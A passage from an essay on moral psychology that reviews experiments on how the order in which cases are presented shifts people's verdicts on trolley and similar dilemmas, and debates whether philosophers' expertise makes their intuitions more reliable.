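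If so, the aversion should also affect other cases that follow Push. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a case they call PosPush. Three people are standing on the track, and a bystander can push them to safety, but the train will then kill someone further along. PosPush averaged 4.27 when it came first and 4.34 after Push. Judging Push first did not make PosPush seem worse, even though both cases involve pushing people and a death on the track. A defender of the emotional explanation could reply that aversion only spreads to cases that arouse no positive feeling of their own. Wiegmann and Waldmann consider this reply, but point to two studies from 2013 that found no difference in emotional involvement between Push and Switch.

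Another way to test the emotional explanation is to make the first case less upsetting. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) paired Switch with a version of Drop. Participants distinguished more sharply between the cases when Switch came first, and the researchers count this as evidence against the emotional explanation. The evidence is weak, because neither case's own rating changed significantly with order, and the emotional explanation would predict a smaller effect after a less upsetting case anyway. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 figures are stronger evidence against it, because reading Drop first raised the equivalency rating at least as much as reading Push first did. If physical contact with the victim arouses the relevant emotion, Push should have had the larger effect.

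### A wish to answer consistently

People may want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to kill one person to save several may feel bound to say so again about Switch, where the numbers are the same. On its own, this explanation predicts the wrong pattern, because someone who has approved of flipping the switch should feel the same pressure to approve of the push.

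Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested in 2012 that when people's verdicts on the two cases conflict, they revise the one backed by the weaker intuition. Most people feel strongly that the push is wrong, partly because of their emotional reaction, and less strongly that flipping the switch is right, so they would revise their verdict on the switch.

Wiegmann and colleagues speculate instead that the order effect arises because people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. A parent who forbids a child to play with knives has a reason ready, but nobody explains why the child may breathe. A participant who first condemns the push may therefore think of a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and then apply it to Switch. Someone who first approves of flipping the switch doesn't need a rule, so they have none to apply to Push.

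To test whether firmness of opinion explains the asymmetry, Wiegmann and Waldmann raised the number of people saved to 1,000. When each case came first, Push averaged 3.08, close to the midpoint of the scale, and Switch averaged 4.94. If people hold verdicts near the midpoint less firmly, order should have affected Push more than Switch. But Switch still fell to 3.66 after Push, while Push rose only to 3.37 after Switch, a change that chance could easily explain.

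Wiegmann and Waldmann regard this as a refutation. It is evidence against the idea that ratings near the midpoint are easier to shift, but the two inferred confidence from the ratings without asking participants how sure they were. An average near the midpoint can also come from people who hold firm and opposite views.

### Transfer of a causal description

Wiegmann and Waldmann's own theory is about how people picture the causes and effects in each case. In Push, a single chain runs from the push through the man's death to the rescue, so anyone tracing how the push leads to the rescue has to consider the death. In Switch, flipping the switch starts two branches, one that saves three people and one that kills one person, and a reader can attend to either branch alone.

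They argue that, by default, people see Switch as saving and Push as killing. Someone who has just judged Push applies the description "this action kills a person" to Switch, where it fits the branch that leads to the death. After judging Switch, people can't apply "this action saves people" to Push in the same way, because the path to the rescue includes the death. The theory therefore predicts a shift only when the description of the first case fits a separate path in the second, and when people would ordinarily judge the two cases differently.

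This account explains why Push and PosPush don't affect each other: each has a single chain, and the two chains highlight different outcomes. It also predicts that judging PosPush first will make Switch look better. The average rating for Switch did rise, from 4.28 to 4.69, but the increase was significant only on a one-sided test.

Wiegmann and Waldmann found firmer support in stories not set on a railway, which involved a burning house, a shark and poisonous fumes. Each story had a single-chain version and a version with two branches. In the single-chain version of the fumes story, someone could drag a patient into a gas-filled room so that his body absorbs the gas. In the branching version, someone could redirect the gas into another patient's room. Across the three stories, the average rating for the branching versions fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when a single-chain version came first. The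 average for the single-chain versions barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.69. The shift also occurred when the two versions came from different stories, so it doesn't depend on the cases looking alike.

In a final experiment, participants rated each action from 1 ("a clear case of killing") to 6 ("a clear case of saving"). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while the rating for Push hardly changed. The theory predicts this, but the result does not establish that describing Switch as closer to killing causes the harsher verdict. People might instead call flipping the switch killing because they have come to think worse of it.

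### Sacrificing teacups

If causal structure produces the asymmetry, the asymmetry should appear no matter what gets destroyed. Mihailov and colleagues tested this with cases devised by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon, in which teacups replace people. In one, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can divert it so that it smashes only one. In the other, someone can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it.

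The effect of order depended on the question. When 333 participants judged whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking cups, order made no significant difference. When another 311 judged whether the person should sacrifice the cup, order affected both cases. Participants found diverting the train less acceptable if they had first judged throwing a cup, and throwing a cup more acceptable if they had first judged diverting the train.

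The wording of the question can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment with human victims, Mihailov and colleagues asked some participants whether the agent had broken the rule not to kill. The asymmetry returned, although the change in Switch was just short of statistical significance (p = .053).

These results are hard to explain with the causal theory. The teacup cases have the same causal structure as Switch and Push, so the theory predicts the usual asymmetry, and it doesn't explain why the throw looks better after the diversion. Mihailov and colleagues still think that their results as a whole support the theory. They suggest that causal paths matter less when the things destroyed have no rights, which would preserve the theory but limit it to cases about people. They call the symmetrical effect a puzzle that needs replication.

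The teacup cases are at least as hard to explain by emotion, since hardly anyone is upset by a broken cup. A wish for consistency would explain them rather well, because if people have no strong feelings about either case, each verdict should be free to move towards the other.

### Revising a general belief

Judging the first case may change a belief that bears on both. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave participants a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority rejected the action that would do the most good overall. This judgment contradicted a utilitarian principle that the participants otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, they became less committed to the principle, and the change persisted.

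Push could work in the same way. A reader who starts out believing that one should always save the greater number can't accept the push, so she loses confidence in the principle. She then has less reason to approve of flipping the switch in Switch. A reader who starts with Switch meets no such counterexample, because her verdict there agrees with the principle.

Horne and colleagues' finding supports the first half of this explanation, that a verdict weakens belief in a principle. The other experiments fit less well with the second half, that this weakened belief changes the next verdict. The same principle supports pushing three people to safety in PosPush, yet judging Push first did not lower the ratings of that case. Participants may have approved of PosPush for other reasons, but then weaker belief in the principle explains only some of the shifts.

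### Verdicts that move apart

So far, whenever a verdict has shifted, it has moved towards the previous one. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, found a pair of cases in which the verdict moved away from the previous one. They ran five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all lay people, using legal cases instead of trolley problems. The paper appeared as a preprint in August 2025, and a peer-reviewed version followed in *Behavioral Sciences* the next month.

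Their first study found the familiar pattern. Participants read about a hospital asking a court whether a patient may end his life on its premises and donate his organs. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, they rated the request 57.9 out of 100 if they saw that case first, but 43.4 if they saw it after a similar request from a patient with depression. The order did not significantly change the rating of the depression case.

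The second study involved starving sailors on a lifeboat who kill and eat one of the crew. In one version, the crew draw lots and the captain loses. In the other, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice. Participants rated the reasonableness of the defence in the apprentice case at 51.5 out of 100 when they read it first, and at 36.2 when they read it after the more acceptable captain case. Ratings for the captain case were about the same in either order. A third study repeated the result, with 71% of participants convicting the apprentice's killers when they judged that case alone and 92% convicting them after judging the captain case.

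A wish to give matching answers can't explain this. A better explanation might be that the captain case made participants notice that the sailors could have drawn lots. Troop and Lagnado tested this by having a prosecutor point it out. When he said it plainly, 75% of participants convicted, hardly more than the 71% who convicted without the remark. Neither a more vivid speech about a real crew that drew lots nor discussing the case in groups made a significant difference.

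These failures don't rule out noticing as the cause. Even after the vivid speech, only 37% of participants mentioned a fairer way of choosing when asked what the sailors could have done differently. Judging a case may also impress a point on people more than hearing a lawyer make it. In the preprint, Troop and Lagnado called their results inconsistent with existing explanations based on either consistency or noticing, but in the published version they call them partly consistent with noticing.

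### Which mechanisms would give a reason

Order effects occur even in cases about teacups, so emotion can't be the only cause. The evidence doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. Causal transfer best explains the asymmetry in life-and-death cases but fails in the teacup cases, which a wish for consistency explains better. Neither predicts that verdicts will move apart. Several mechanisms may contribute, in different proportions for different cases. Wiegmann co-authored most of the experiments that favour causal transfer, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

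In the talk *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas and its implication for the reliability of moral intuitions*, Wiegmann asked if knowing the mechanism could help settle whether moral intuitions are reliable. It could help with premise 2, because only some of the mechanisms give the reader a reason to change the verdict.

Carried-over emotion gives a judge no reason to change her verdict on the next case. Her aversion to pushing someone is a response to the push and has no bearing on whether flipping a switch is wrong. Wiegmann and colleagues mention a possible exception: if moral judgment consists partly of emotion, order might be morally relevant because it changes what people feel. They doubt that any philosopher would defend this.

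A wish to appear consistent is no reason to give the next case the same verdict, since it concerns the reader's reputation. A reader who thinks the cases are alike does have a reason, if they are alike in the respects that matter. Revising a principle after a counterexample can also be reasonable, if the verdict on the counterexample is sound. Whether it is legitimate to learn from an earlier case in this way depends on one's view of reflective equilibrium.

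Causal transfer is the hardest to classify. Flipping the switch does kill somebody, and a reader who overlooked this until she had judged Push has learned something relevant. But according to Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory, attending to the killing draws attention away from the saving. If she has exchanged one partial view for another, her verdict is no better informed than if she had judged the switch case first. Their scale from killing to saving can't distinguish these possibilities, because a participant would move towards the killing end whether she came to see both aspects clearly or lost sight of the rescue.

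## How much unreliability an order effect shows

If whatever moved Ruth's verdict on Switch gave her no good reason to change it, Premise 3 implies that she is unreliable to the extent that order sways her. An experiment that compares two groups can't measure that extent for Ruth herself, but we can use its results to calculate a minimum error rate for the judges as a group.

### The least error that order guarantees

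Two groups of equal size read the cases in different orders and then judge whether Push and Switch are morally the same or different. Exactly one answer is correct. A share p of the first group says "same", and a larger share q of the second group does.

If "different" is correct, everyone who said "same" is wrong, so the average error is (p + q)/2. If "same" is correct, everyone who said "different" is wrong, and the average error is 1 − (p + q)/2. Each of these can be rewritten to bring out the gap between the groups:

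- (p + q)/2 = p + (q − p)/2
- 1 − (p + q)/2 = (1 − q) + (q − p)/2

Neither p nor 1 − q can be negative, so the average error is at least (q − p)/2, or half the gap, whichever answer is correct. This is because people whose answer depends on the order are right in one order and wrong in the other.

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, 24% of respondents rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. This 21-point gap implies that at least 10.5% of the answers were wrong. Even if order had reversed every answer, the guaranteed error would be only 50%. Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing effects can't by themselves show that intuitions are wrong more often than right.

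### Disagreement guarantees more

The same derivation gives a higher minimum when applied to the whole split of opinion instead of the gap. On average, 34.5% of respondents said "same" and 65.5% said "different". Only one answer can be correct, so at least 34.5% of the answers were wrong, more than three times the minimum that the order effect guarantees. The two minimums differ by 24 percentage points, which is the share of respondents who rated the cases the same even when Switch came first.

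The minimum from the split cannot be lower than the minimum from order, and it is often much higher. The table gives both minimums for results from the 2015 study and the 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, assuming the two orders are equally common.

| Answer | Share giving it in each order | Least error, from order alone | Least error, from the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch the same (2015) | 24%, 45% | 10.5% | 34.5% |
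| Drop and Switch the same (2015) | 46%, 70% | 12% | 42% |
| Both cases the same, ethics specialists (2015) | 26%, 56% | 15% | 41% |
| Both cases the same, other philosophers (2015) | 42%, 52% | 5% | 47% |
| Diverting the trolley is acceptable (2008) | 94%, 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable (2008) | 46%, 48% | 1% | 47% |

In the last row, order made almost no difference to whether people accepted the push, so the group would pass a test of order invariance. But people split almost evenly, so nearly half of them were wrong, whichever answer is right. The two measures also give different results for the ethics specialists, who look worse than their colleagues by order effects but slightly better by the split. A critic who wants to show that philosophers are often wrong about these cases would do better to cite their disagreement than the order effects.

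An order effect still gives philosophers a reason for doubt beyond their disagreement. When they disagree, each can believe that she is in the half that sees the case correctly, but this is harder to believe if her answer depended on which case she read first. Of every 100 respondents who read Push first, 45 rated the cases the same, as Ruth did. Only 24 in 100 did so when Switch came first, so at least 21 of those 45, or about 47%, would have rated the cases differently if they had read them in the other order. Of every 100 who read Switch first, 76 rated the cases differently, as Daniel did, and at least 21 of those 76, or about 28%, would have rated them the same if they had read Push first. These figures ignore sampling error, but they suggest that Ruth has more reason for doubt than Daniel.

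All of these calculations use identical ratings as an imperfect proxy for the judgment that the cases are morally equivalent. Someone who thinks the push is slightly worse may still give both cases a 6, because the scale has only seven steps. Someone else may rate the cases 5 and 6 and think both acts are plainly wrong.

The arithmetic also works only if there is a correct answer. If there is no fact about whether Push and Switch are equivalent, or if the question is so vague that either answer is acceptable, a split of opinion doesn't guarantee that anyone is wrong. A critic could still make a different complaint, that a judge who would contradict herself is no use as a guide.

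### Whether most verdicts stay the same

Demaree-Cotton used gaps of this kind to defend moral intuitions. If 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% do under another, she reasoned, there is a 70% chance that a randomly chosen respondent would have answered differently under the other frame. She calculated this chance for each of the experiments she collected on order, wording and similar influences. In Haidt and Baron's story about the car sale, 88% of people who began with the stranger rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend. By her method, 22% of the answers depended on order and 78% did not.

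Across the statistically significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's survey, an average of 80% of answers would have stayed the same if the framing had been different. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if the believer should put the probability of error as high as 45%. In her survey, the average chance that framing had determined an answer was only 20%, although the highest figure was 40%. She thought that 80% was probably good enough for a belief to be justified until further evidence overturns it, though she admitted that her intuitions about the cut-off weren't strong. Only four of the thirty significant effects left fewer than 70% of answers unchanged, and three of those came from Wiegmann and colleagues' small experiment. The 2015 results for Push and Drop, which her survey doesn't include, are close to her average, at 79% and 76%.

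Her conclusion that intuitions are around 80% reliable doesn't follow. Andow objects that she confuses reliability with consistency, since people can give consistently incorrect answers. Her method doesn't measure error from sources other than framing, so a group that unanimously gave the wrong answer in both orders would score 100%. It also overstates the error that framing must cause. People whose answers depend on the frame are right half the time, so framing that produces a gap of 20 points must cause an error rate of only 10%.

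McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object to an earlier step, which treats the difference between two groups as the chance that a randomly selected person's verdict depends on the frame. They are right, because the difference measures only the net change. If some respondents move from "different" to "same" when Push comes first and others move the opposite way, the two movements partly cancel out. Given the figures of 24% and 45%, the order could change the answers of as few as 21% of people or as many as 69%. The objection doesn't affect the minimum errors in the table, because they depend only on how many people in each group gave each answer, not on who would have changed theirs.

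The obvious remedy is to test the same people twice, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four types of framing, but people also change their answers when the presentation stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five, and again about a week later in the same order. On average, 14% of the answers switched between the "should do it" and "should not" sides of the scale. Studies that test the same person in two orders have to allow for this background rate, much as researchers have to allow for random variation in a language model's answers.

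Few of these reversals seem to have come from reflection or discussion. When 241 of the participants came back for a third round, those who had reversed a verdict once were more likely to reverse it again. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they made about a fifth of the reversals.

Demaree-Cotton worried that her average was ambiguous. If 20% of verdicts depend on framing, everyone could be vulnerable a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people could be vulnerable all the time. She suspected that the truth was somewhere in between. In the week-to-week study, 46% of participants reversed no verdict, 33% reversed one, and hardly anyone reversed more than three. Many participants were therefore slightly unstable over time. This doesn't support the idea that a small group of people is always unstable, though susceptibility to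 order may have a different pattern.

She also worries that several influences may act on a verdict at once. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one did would be about 49%. Demaree-Cotton replied that nobody had tested how such influences combine, and in 2021 McDonald and colleagues said this was still unclear.

The dispute is partly about what premise 3 requires. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the principle linking order effects to unreliability is ambiguous. On one reading, the experiments support the observation needed to apply the principle, but the principle is false. On the other, the experiments only weakly support that observation. Demaree-Cotton's distinction raises a similar difficulty for critics, because plenty of evidence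 shows that order affects some verdicts, but much less shows that it determines most of them.

### What the meta-analysis of wording adds

McDonald and colleagues also combined the published experiments on valence framing, the contrast between descriptions such as "lives saved" and "lives lost". They found 109 articles reporting 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group of people, wording shifted moral judgments by an average of 0.50 standard deviations.

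That average is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were largely missing from the literature, and suspiciously many results fell at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues applied a standard correction, which adds hypothetical missing results until the distribution is symmetrical. Adding 93 such results lowered the average effect to 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but still statistically significant.

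These figures can be roughly converted for comparison with Demaree-Cotton's. If people's opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 standard deviations can produce a gap of at most about 20 percentage points between the groups, and an effect of 0.22 a gap of at most about 9. By this conversion, McDonald and colleagues' uncorrected effect is about the size Demaree-Cotton had already found, and their corrected effect is less than half that. Their estimate therefore doesn't show that she was too optimistic about the size of the effect, although they present their results as evidence that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. Their objection to her inference from groups to individuals is sound.

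The two reviews also drew on different evidence. More than four-fifths of the effects in the meta-analysis came from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem or modified versions of it. Demaree-Cotton left out such problems because they ask people which programme they favour, and choosing a programme may differ from judging whether it is right. In the meta-analysis, the original disease problem produced somewhat larger effects than the other scenarios (0.55 versus 0.46).

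None of this measures order effects, which McDonald and colleagues treat as a separate kind of framing and leave out. Changing the wording gives the reader the same facts in other words, whereas changing the order changes which cases the reader has already judged. Order effects also vary in size. In the 2015 trolley experiment, the shift was 0.18 standard deviations for Push, 0.31 for Drop and 0.62 for Switch, so a single average for "framing" would misrepresent all three.

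### Ratings that move without changing sides

A shift in an average rating is harder to interpret as error than a change in a yes-or-no answer, because the average doesn't show how many people switched sides. The average rating of Push in 2015 fell from 5.5 to 5.2 when it came second, which is still well on the bad side of the midpoint. A fall of that size could have come from 30 people in 100 changing their rating from 6 to 5, all still calling the push bad, or from 10 in 100 changing from 6 to 3, which is on the other side of the midpoint.

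A rating can cross the midpoint without crossing the line between right and wrong. The average for Switch crossed the midpoint in 2015, but a person can think diverting the boxcar is somewhat bad and still permissible. Small changes in ratings are also common. In the week-to-week study, 49% of ratings changed, over three times as many as crossed the midpoint.

Andow argues that philosophers should worry about these smaller shifts too. He imagines that John and Jane agree that it is wrong to claim benefits one isn't legally entitled to, and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they are likely to end up with different views of a just benefits system. If order affects how strong an intuition feels, it can therefore affect which theory a philosopher arrives at, even if it doesn't reverse any verdicts. An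 order effect could also have consequences after it fades. A student who always has the class on climate change straight after the one on reproductive ethics might find some arguments weaker than she otherwise would, and this might influence her choice of research topic.

Andow's argument is plausible, but his data don't isolate the strength of intuitions very well. In the results he takes from Wiegmann and colleagues, only one of the four averages that shifted, the one for Trap, stayed on the same side of the midpoint in both orders. As a remedy, he suggests relying on which answer an intuition favours and ignoring its strength. He doubts that philosophers could fully manage this, because they may weigh their intuitions without noticing.

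### Verdicts people are sure of

If order reverses only verdicts that people are unsure of, premise 3 has little force against their other verdicts. Two studies in Wright's *On intuitional stability* (2010) support this possibility. People's intuitions about particular cases were often stable, and people could tell to some extent by introspection which ones were. Philosophers might therefore be able to set aside the intuitions they feel unsure of and rely on the others.

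Andow accepts that confidence predicts whether yes-or-no answers to a case are stable, but denies that this makes confident intuitions immune to order effects. Suppose that order moves everyone one point down a six-point scale, on which 4 and above count as agreement. A person at 6 moves to 5 and still agrees, while a person at 4 moves to 3 and now disagrees. Order has affected both equally, but only the less confident person's answer has changed. The confident person's shift matters if the strength of intuitions counts in moral theorising, but it doesn't affect the minimum error, which depends only on which answer people give.

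A more serious difficulty for Wright's proposal is that philosophers may misjudge how stable their opinions are, as those who reported a stable opinion in 2015 apparently did. But they were answering a general question about their opinions, and how sure someone feels about a particular case may be a better guide. Stable judgments can also be false. Many people were once sure that slavery was permissible, and would have said so whatever order the cases came in.

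### Verdicts outside trolley cases

Demaree-Cotton expected everyday verdicts to be more stable than verdicts on dilemmas. Research on non-moral framing suggests that framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes or are personally involved, and runaway trolleys are remote from most people's lives and hard to judge. She mentions the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, who insists that no change of wording or context would shake his belief that torturing and humiliating a child is wrong. He is very probably right about that belief, but she acknowledges that the general prediction still needs testing.

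Some of the evidence points the other way. Haidt and Baron's car sale is a fairly ordinary lie, and order changed the comparison between friend and stranger by 22 points. In Troop and Lagnado's lifeboat case, judging the captain's case first raised convictions from 71% to 92%. This 21-point gap equals the one for Push and Switch, so it also guarantees 10.5% error. But because most people convicted in both conditions, the split between convicting and acquitting guarantees only 18.5% error, compared with 34.5% for the trolley pair.

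Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also compared the week-to-week stability of ratings of their dilemmas with that of responses to other questionnaires about morality. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement in how people rank relative to one another. Published figures for the other questionnaires ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, so ratings of the dilemmas were not unusually unstable. The comparison is rough, since some of those questionnaires ask about general moral statements instead of particular acts, and none of the figures measures sensitivity to order. Still, it weakens the suggestion that people's judgments are unstable only in bizarre cases.

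Researchers therefore have to measure the size of an order effect for each kind of case, and they have done so mainly for cases they expected to be unstable. Stable verdicts on easy cases would do little to defend philosophers' expertise, because people don't need an expert to tell them that torturing a child is wrong. If they consult a moral philosopher at all, it will be about a question like whether to withdraw life support from a patient who left no instructions, where opinions are divided and less firmly held.

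## Whether a survey verdict tests the expertise philosophers claim

Someone who believes in philosophical expertise can accept that the order of the cases affected the answers and still deny that the survey tested what philosophers are good at. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a short description of a runaway boxcar, and in their 2015 study even respondents who were told to reflect typically answered in under two minutes. A hospital that asks a moral philosopher about withdrawing life support, by contrast, will probably give her the patient's history and several days to think.

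### The expertise defence

Defenders often argue by analogy. Kirk Ludwig pointed out in 2007 that ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about the sizes of infinite collections, but nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Timothy Williamson drew a similar comparison with physics in "Philosophical Expertise and the Burden of Proof" (2011), which Rini quotes at length in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. Undergraduates who haven't studied physics are bad at laboratory experiments, yet no one expects physicists to stop work and investigate whether they are too. Williamson thought philosophers deserved the same treatment over thought experiments. He granted that laboratory standards are doubtless higher, but thought it foolish to change an established method without serious evidence that the change would improve the discipline.

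The analogies don't explain what philosophers do better, but Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* describes two kinds of mistakes that training might prevent. A reader can misunderstand a case, for example by missing that the agent in Push uses the heavy man against his will. A reader can also understand the case but base the verdict on a superficial detail, such as whether flipping a railway switch is legal. Philosophers plausibly make fewer mistakes of both kinds, because they spend years constructing and comparing such cases and learn early to separate legal questions from moral ones.

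Some readers grasp everything relevant and still give the wrong verdict. Kauppinen thinks philosophers' distinctions help prevent this mistake. The person on the side-track in Switch has a right not to be killed, which may make an ordinary reader uneasy about flipping the switch. An ethicist knows that an act can infringe a right and still be permissible, so she needn't take her unease as a sign that the act is wrong.

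The usual version of the defence, which Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) call the "immune experts" version in *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, is about the quality of philosophers' verdicts. Rini adds the more modest possibility that philosophers' verdicts are as shaky as anyone's, but philosophers are better at recognising the shaky ones and giving them little weight. Kauppinen's example is Jeff McMahan, who imagines a careful driver whose car is about to kill a pedestrian in a freak accident. McMahan thinks the pedestrian is permitted to kill the driver to save herself. This fits his theory, but he doesn't treat it as a triumph, because most people have only weak intuitions about the case. His answer on a scale from 1 to 7 would not show this restraint.

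### Who has to prove what

Williamson puts the burden of proof on critics of the established method, while Weinberg and colleagues put it on the defenders. Nado observes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate has turned on this question. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong looked to the law for a rule that might settle such disputes. He examined rules based on the form of a claim, on degrees of belief and on consequences, and found that none of them helps. If he is right, neither side can win just because the other has failed to prove its case.

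The answer may also depend on who is asking. Williamson's presumption would allow philosophers to carry on with their method. But a hospital committee deciding whether to defer to a philosopher needs some positive reason to think her judgment is better than its own, and it isn't enough that nobody has discredited her profession's method.

In any case, Williamson asked for serious evidence, and the experiments since 2012 are at least an attempt to supply it.

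### Practice without clear feedback

Weinberg and colleagues argued that philosophers' intuitions about cases receive nothing like the feedback people need to improve. A chess player who misjudges a position loses the game, and a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but nothing visible happens when an ethicist wrongly calls an act permissible. Kauppinen accepts that this lack of feedback is a difficulty.

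Jesper Ryberg raised two further doubts in "Moral Intuitions and the Expertise Defence" (2013). In one, he argued that a novice shown a difficult chess position has hardly any intuition about it, because strong intuitions in chess come from experience. But people who have never studied philosophy readily give strong verdicts on difficult moral cases. Ryberg inferred that philosophers' moral intuitions don't come from their special experience. Rini replies that ordinary people also diagnose their own illnesses and say whether defendants are guilty, and this doesn't show that doctors and judges lack expertise. Her reply is convincing, because experience can improve an ability that novices already have.

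Ryberg's other doubt is harder to answer. Mathematicians can check an intuition by finding a proof, and chess players by winning. A philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a counter-intuitive implication doesn't usually find out later that she was right, since the intuition was her reason for rejecting it. Rini replies that philosophers check each intuition against many other intuitions and principles, and that physicists and doctors also justify observations and theories by how well they fit together. But a theory about a drug has to fit with whether patients recover, which a doctor can't adjust to suit the theory. Rini answers this objection by saying that observations may depend on theory. Even so, if a theory of a disease is bad, some patients will eventually die when it predicted they would live. A philosopher's verdicts may fit together very well even if they are all biased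 in the same direction.

Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues against Ryberg that philosophers do receive sufficient feedback about the quality of their intuitions. Colleagues do tell each other when they disagree, but this may teach a philosopher to agree with her colleagues without making her verdicts more accurate. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates for three and a half years and compared their verdicts on several thought experiments with other people's. According to *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the researchers attributed the differences to the students having learned the standard interpretations of those cases. These interpretations may be correct, but learning them doesn't give a student a skill she can use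 on a new case.

Skill with language doesn't seem to be enough either. Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot found some differences between philosophers and lay people in this area, but report that these neither reduced the most relevant bias nor made philosophers' judgments appreciably more accurate (quoted in Daily Nous, *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*).

### Settled views and fresh reactions

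Rini mainly objects that the 2012 experiment set philosophers and lay people different tasks. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, he wouldn't need to work out an answer, because he has defended one for decades. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem should likewise report the view she already holds, and reading Push first can't change what she decided years ago.

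Rini considers four explanations of why order affected some philosophers anyway. Some respondents may not have been experts, and some may have answered too inattentively to recognise the cases. Others may have had no view until they had to answer the questionnaire. She notes that in a survey that offered philosophers a wider range of answers, only 47.9% clearly favoured or opposed diverting the trolley. Finally, some may hold views that change from one occasion to the next.

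Rini thinks only the last explanation threatens the expertise defence, and only if the philosophers are unaware of the changes. She points out that Rawls long ago advised moral theorists to discard judgments they make with hesitation or little confidence. Someone who knows that her verdict on Switch changes can follow this advice by not building a theory on that verdict.

Buckwalter, in *Comment on “How not to test for philosophical expertise”*, objects that Rini has no evidence that philosophers answer such questions from memory, or that memory is free of order effects. He adds that many of the seventeen scenarios from 2012 must have been new to them. In one, a lazy builder throws bags of concrete off a roof and kills a passer-by. In another, a firefighter can save five children only by smashing a window with a beam, which will knock a toddler off a platform outside. Philosophers might recognise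 the structure of these cases, but they had no earlier opinions about the particular cases to remember.

If Buckwalter is right that the cases were new to the philosophers, their answers are little evidence of how stable their settled views are. But anyone who consults a philosopher has reason to care about her fresh verdicts too. The hospital's patient is new to her, so she can't answer by recalling what she already thinks about him.

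Schwitzgebel replied to Rini and other critics in December 2015. He thought it unlikely that many respondents had invented their degrees. He and Cushman had recruited philosophers mostly by asking heads of department to forward an email, and most of the philosophers responded within a few days of the email. The median respondent in 2012 spent 40 seconds on the first scenario and 34 on the second, and Schwitzgebel considered this long enough for a thoughtful answer to a short description.

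Schwitzgebel relied on the 2015 experiment to address the other explanations. He and Cushman had designed it after seeing a draft of Rini's criticism. The order effect was no smaller among participants who were asked to reflect or who said their opinions were stable. Schwitzgebel concluded that unstable views were the most plausible explanation and that philosophers largely don't know which of their views are unstable.

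Rini answered that people are reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, especially on a questionnaire with no note saying there is no shame in it. If so, some of the philosophers who claimed stable views knew that theirs were unstable. Including them would have hidden part of any reduction in the order effect that comes from having stable views. But the order effect was not noticeably smaller among the philosophers who claimed stability than among their colleagues, as it should have been if most of them did have stable views.

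Horne and Livengood had made a different criticism, that reading two dilemmas in a questionnaire is unlikely to influence a philosopher for long, and so unlikely to affect her work. Schwitzgebel agreed that the influence would fade, but worried that her opinion might shift from one occasion to the next, depending on what she had just been thinking about.

In their surveys, Schwitzgebel and Cushman questioned each philosopher only once. Rini proposes a better test. Researchers would question the same philosophers at two times, record how confident they were, let them answer "no settled view", and ask whether they believed their verdicts were stable. If philosophers changed verdicts that they had given confidently and had said would not change, this would seriously undermine the expertise defence.

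### What a questionnaire leaves out

Commenting on the 2015 experiment under Daily Nous' *Philosophers*, the philosopher David Wallace thought that training in logical analysis helps people who deliberate over a long period and does much less for quick judgments. He would be far more alarmed if order still mattered after philosophers had thought for a couple of days and defended their answers in a 2,000-word argument. Even then he wouldn't despair, because he thinks peer review and criticism restrain irrationality in philosophy more than any individual's acumen does. Matt Weiner, who had taken part in that experiment or a related one, wrote that none of the available answers let him express his considered view that the right act depends on details the cases left out.

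Kauppinen objects more generally that philosophers use thought experiments to test particular hypotheses, while respondents to an online survey don't know which hypothesis is being tested or which other cases to compare. Thomson, for instance, used Switch to test the idea that doing harm is always wrong when the alternative is merely to allow it. Kauppinen also objects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how bad each act was, when philosophers want to know whether it is permissible.

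The wording of the question can't be the whole explanation. Kauppinen reports that Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer asked professional ethicists about permissibility and still found an order effect. In a version of Push with nine people on the track, 32% accepted pushing the man when the case came first, compared with 55% when it followed a complicated case with six options. Kauppinen replies that no one can weigh six options by intuition, and that most ethicists sensibly avoid such cases. That may be true of the complicated case, but the ethicists' verdicts on the simple one also changed.

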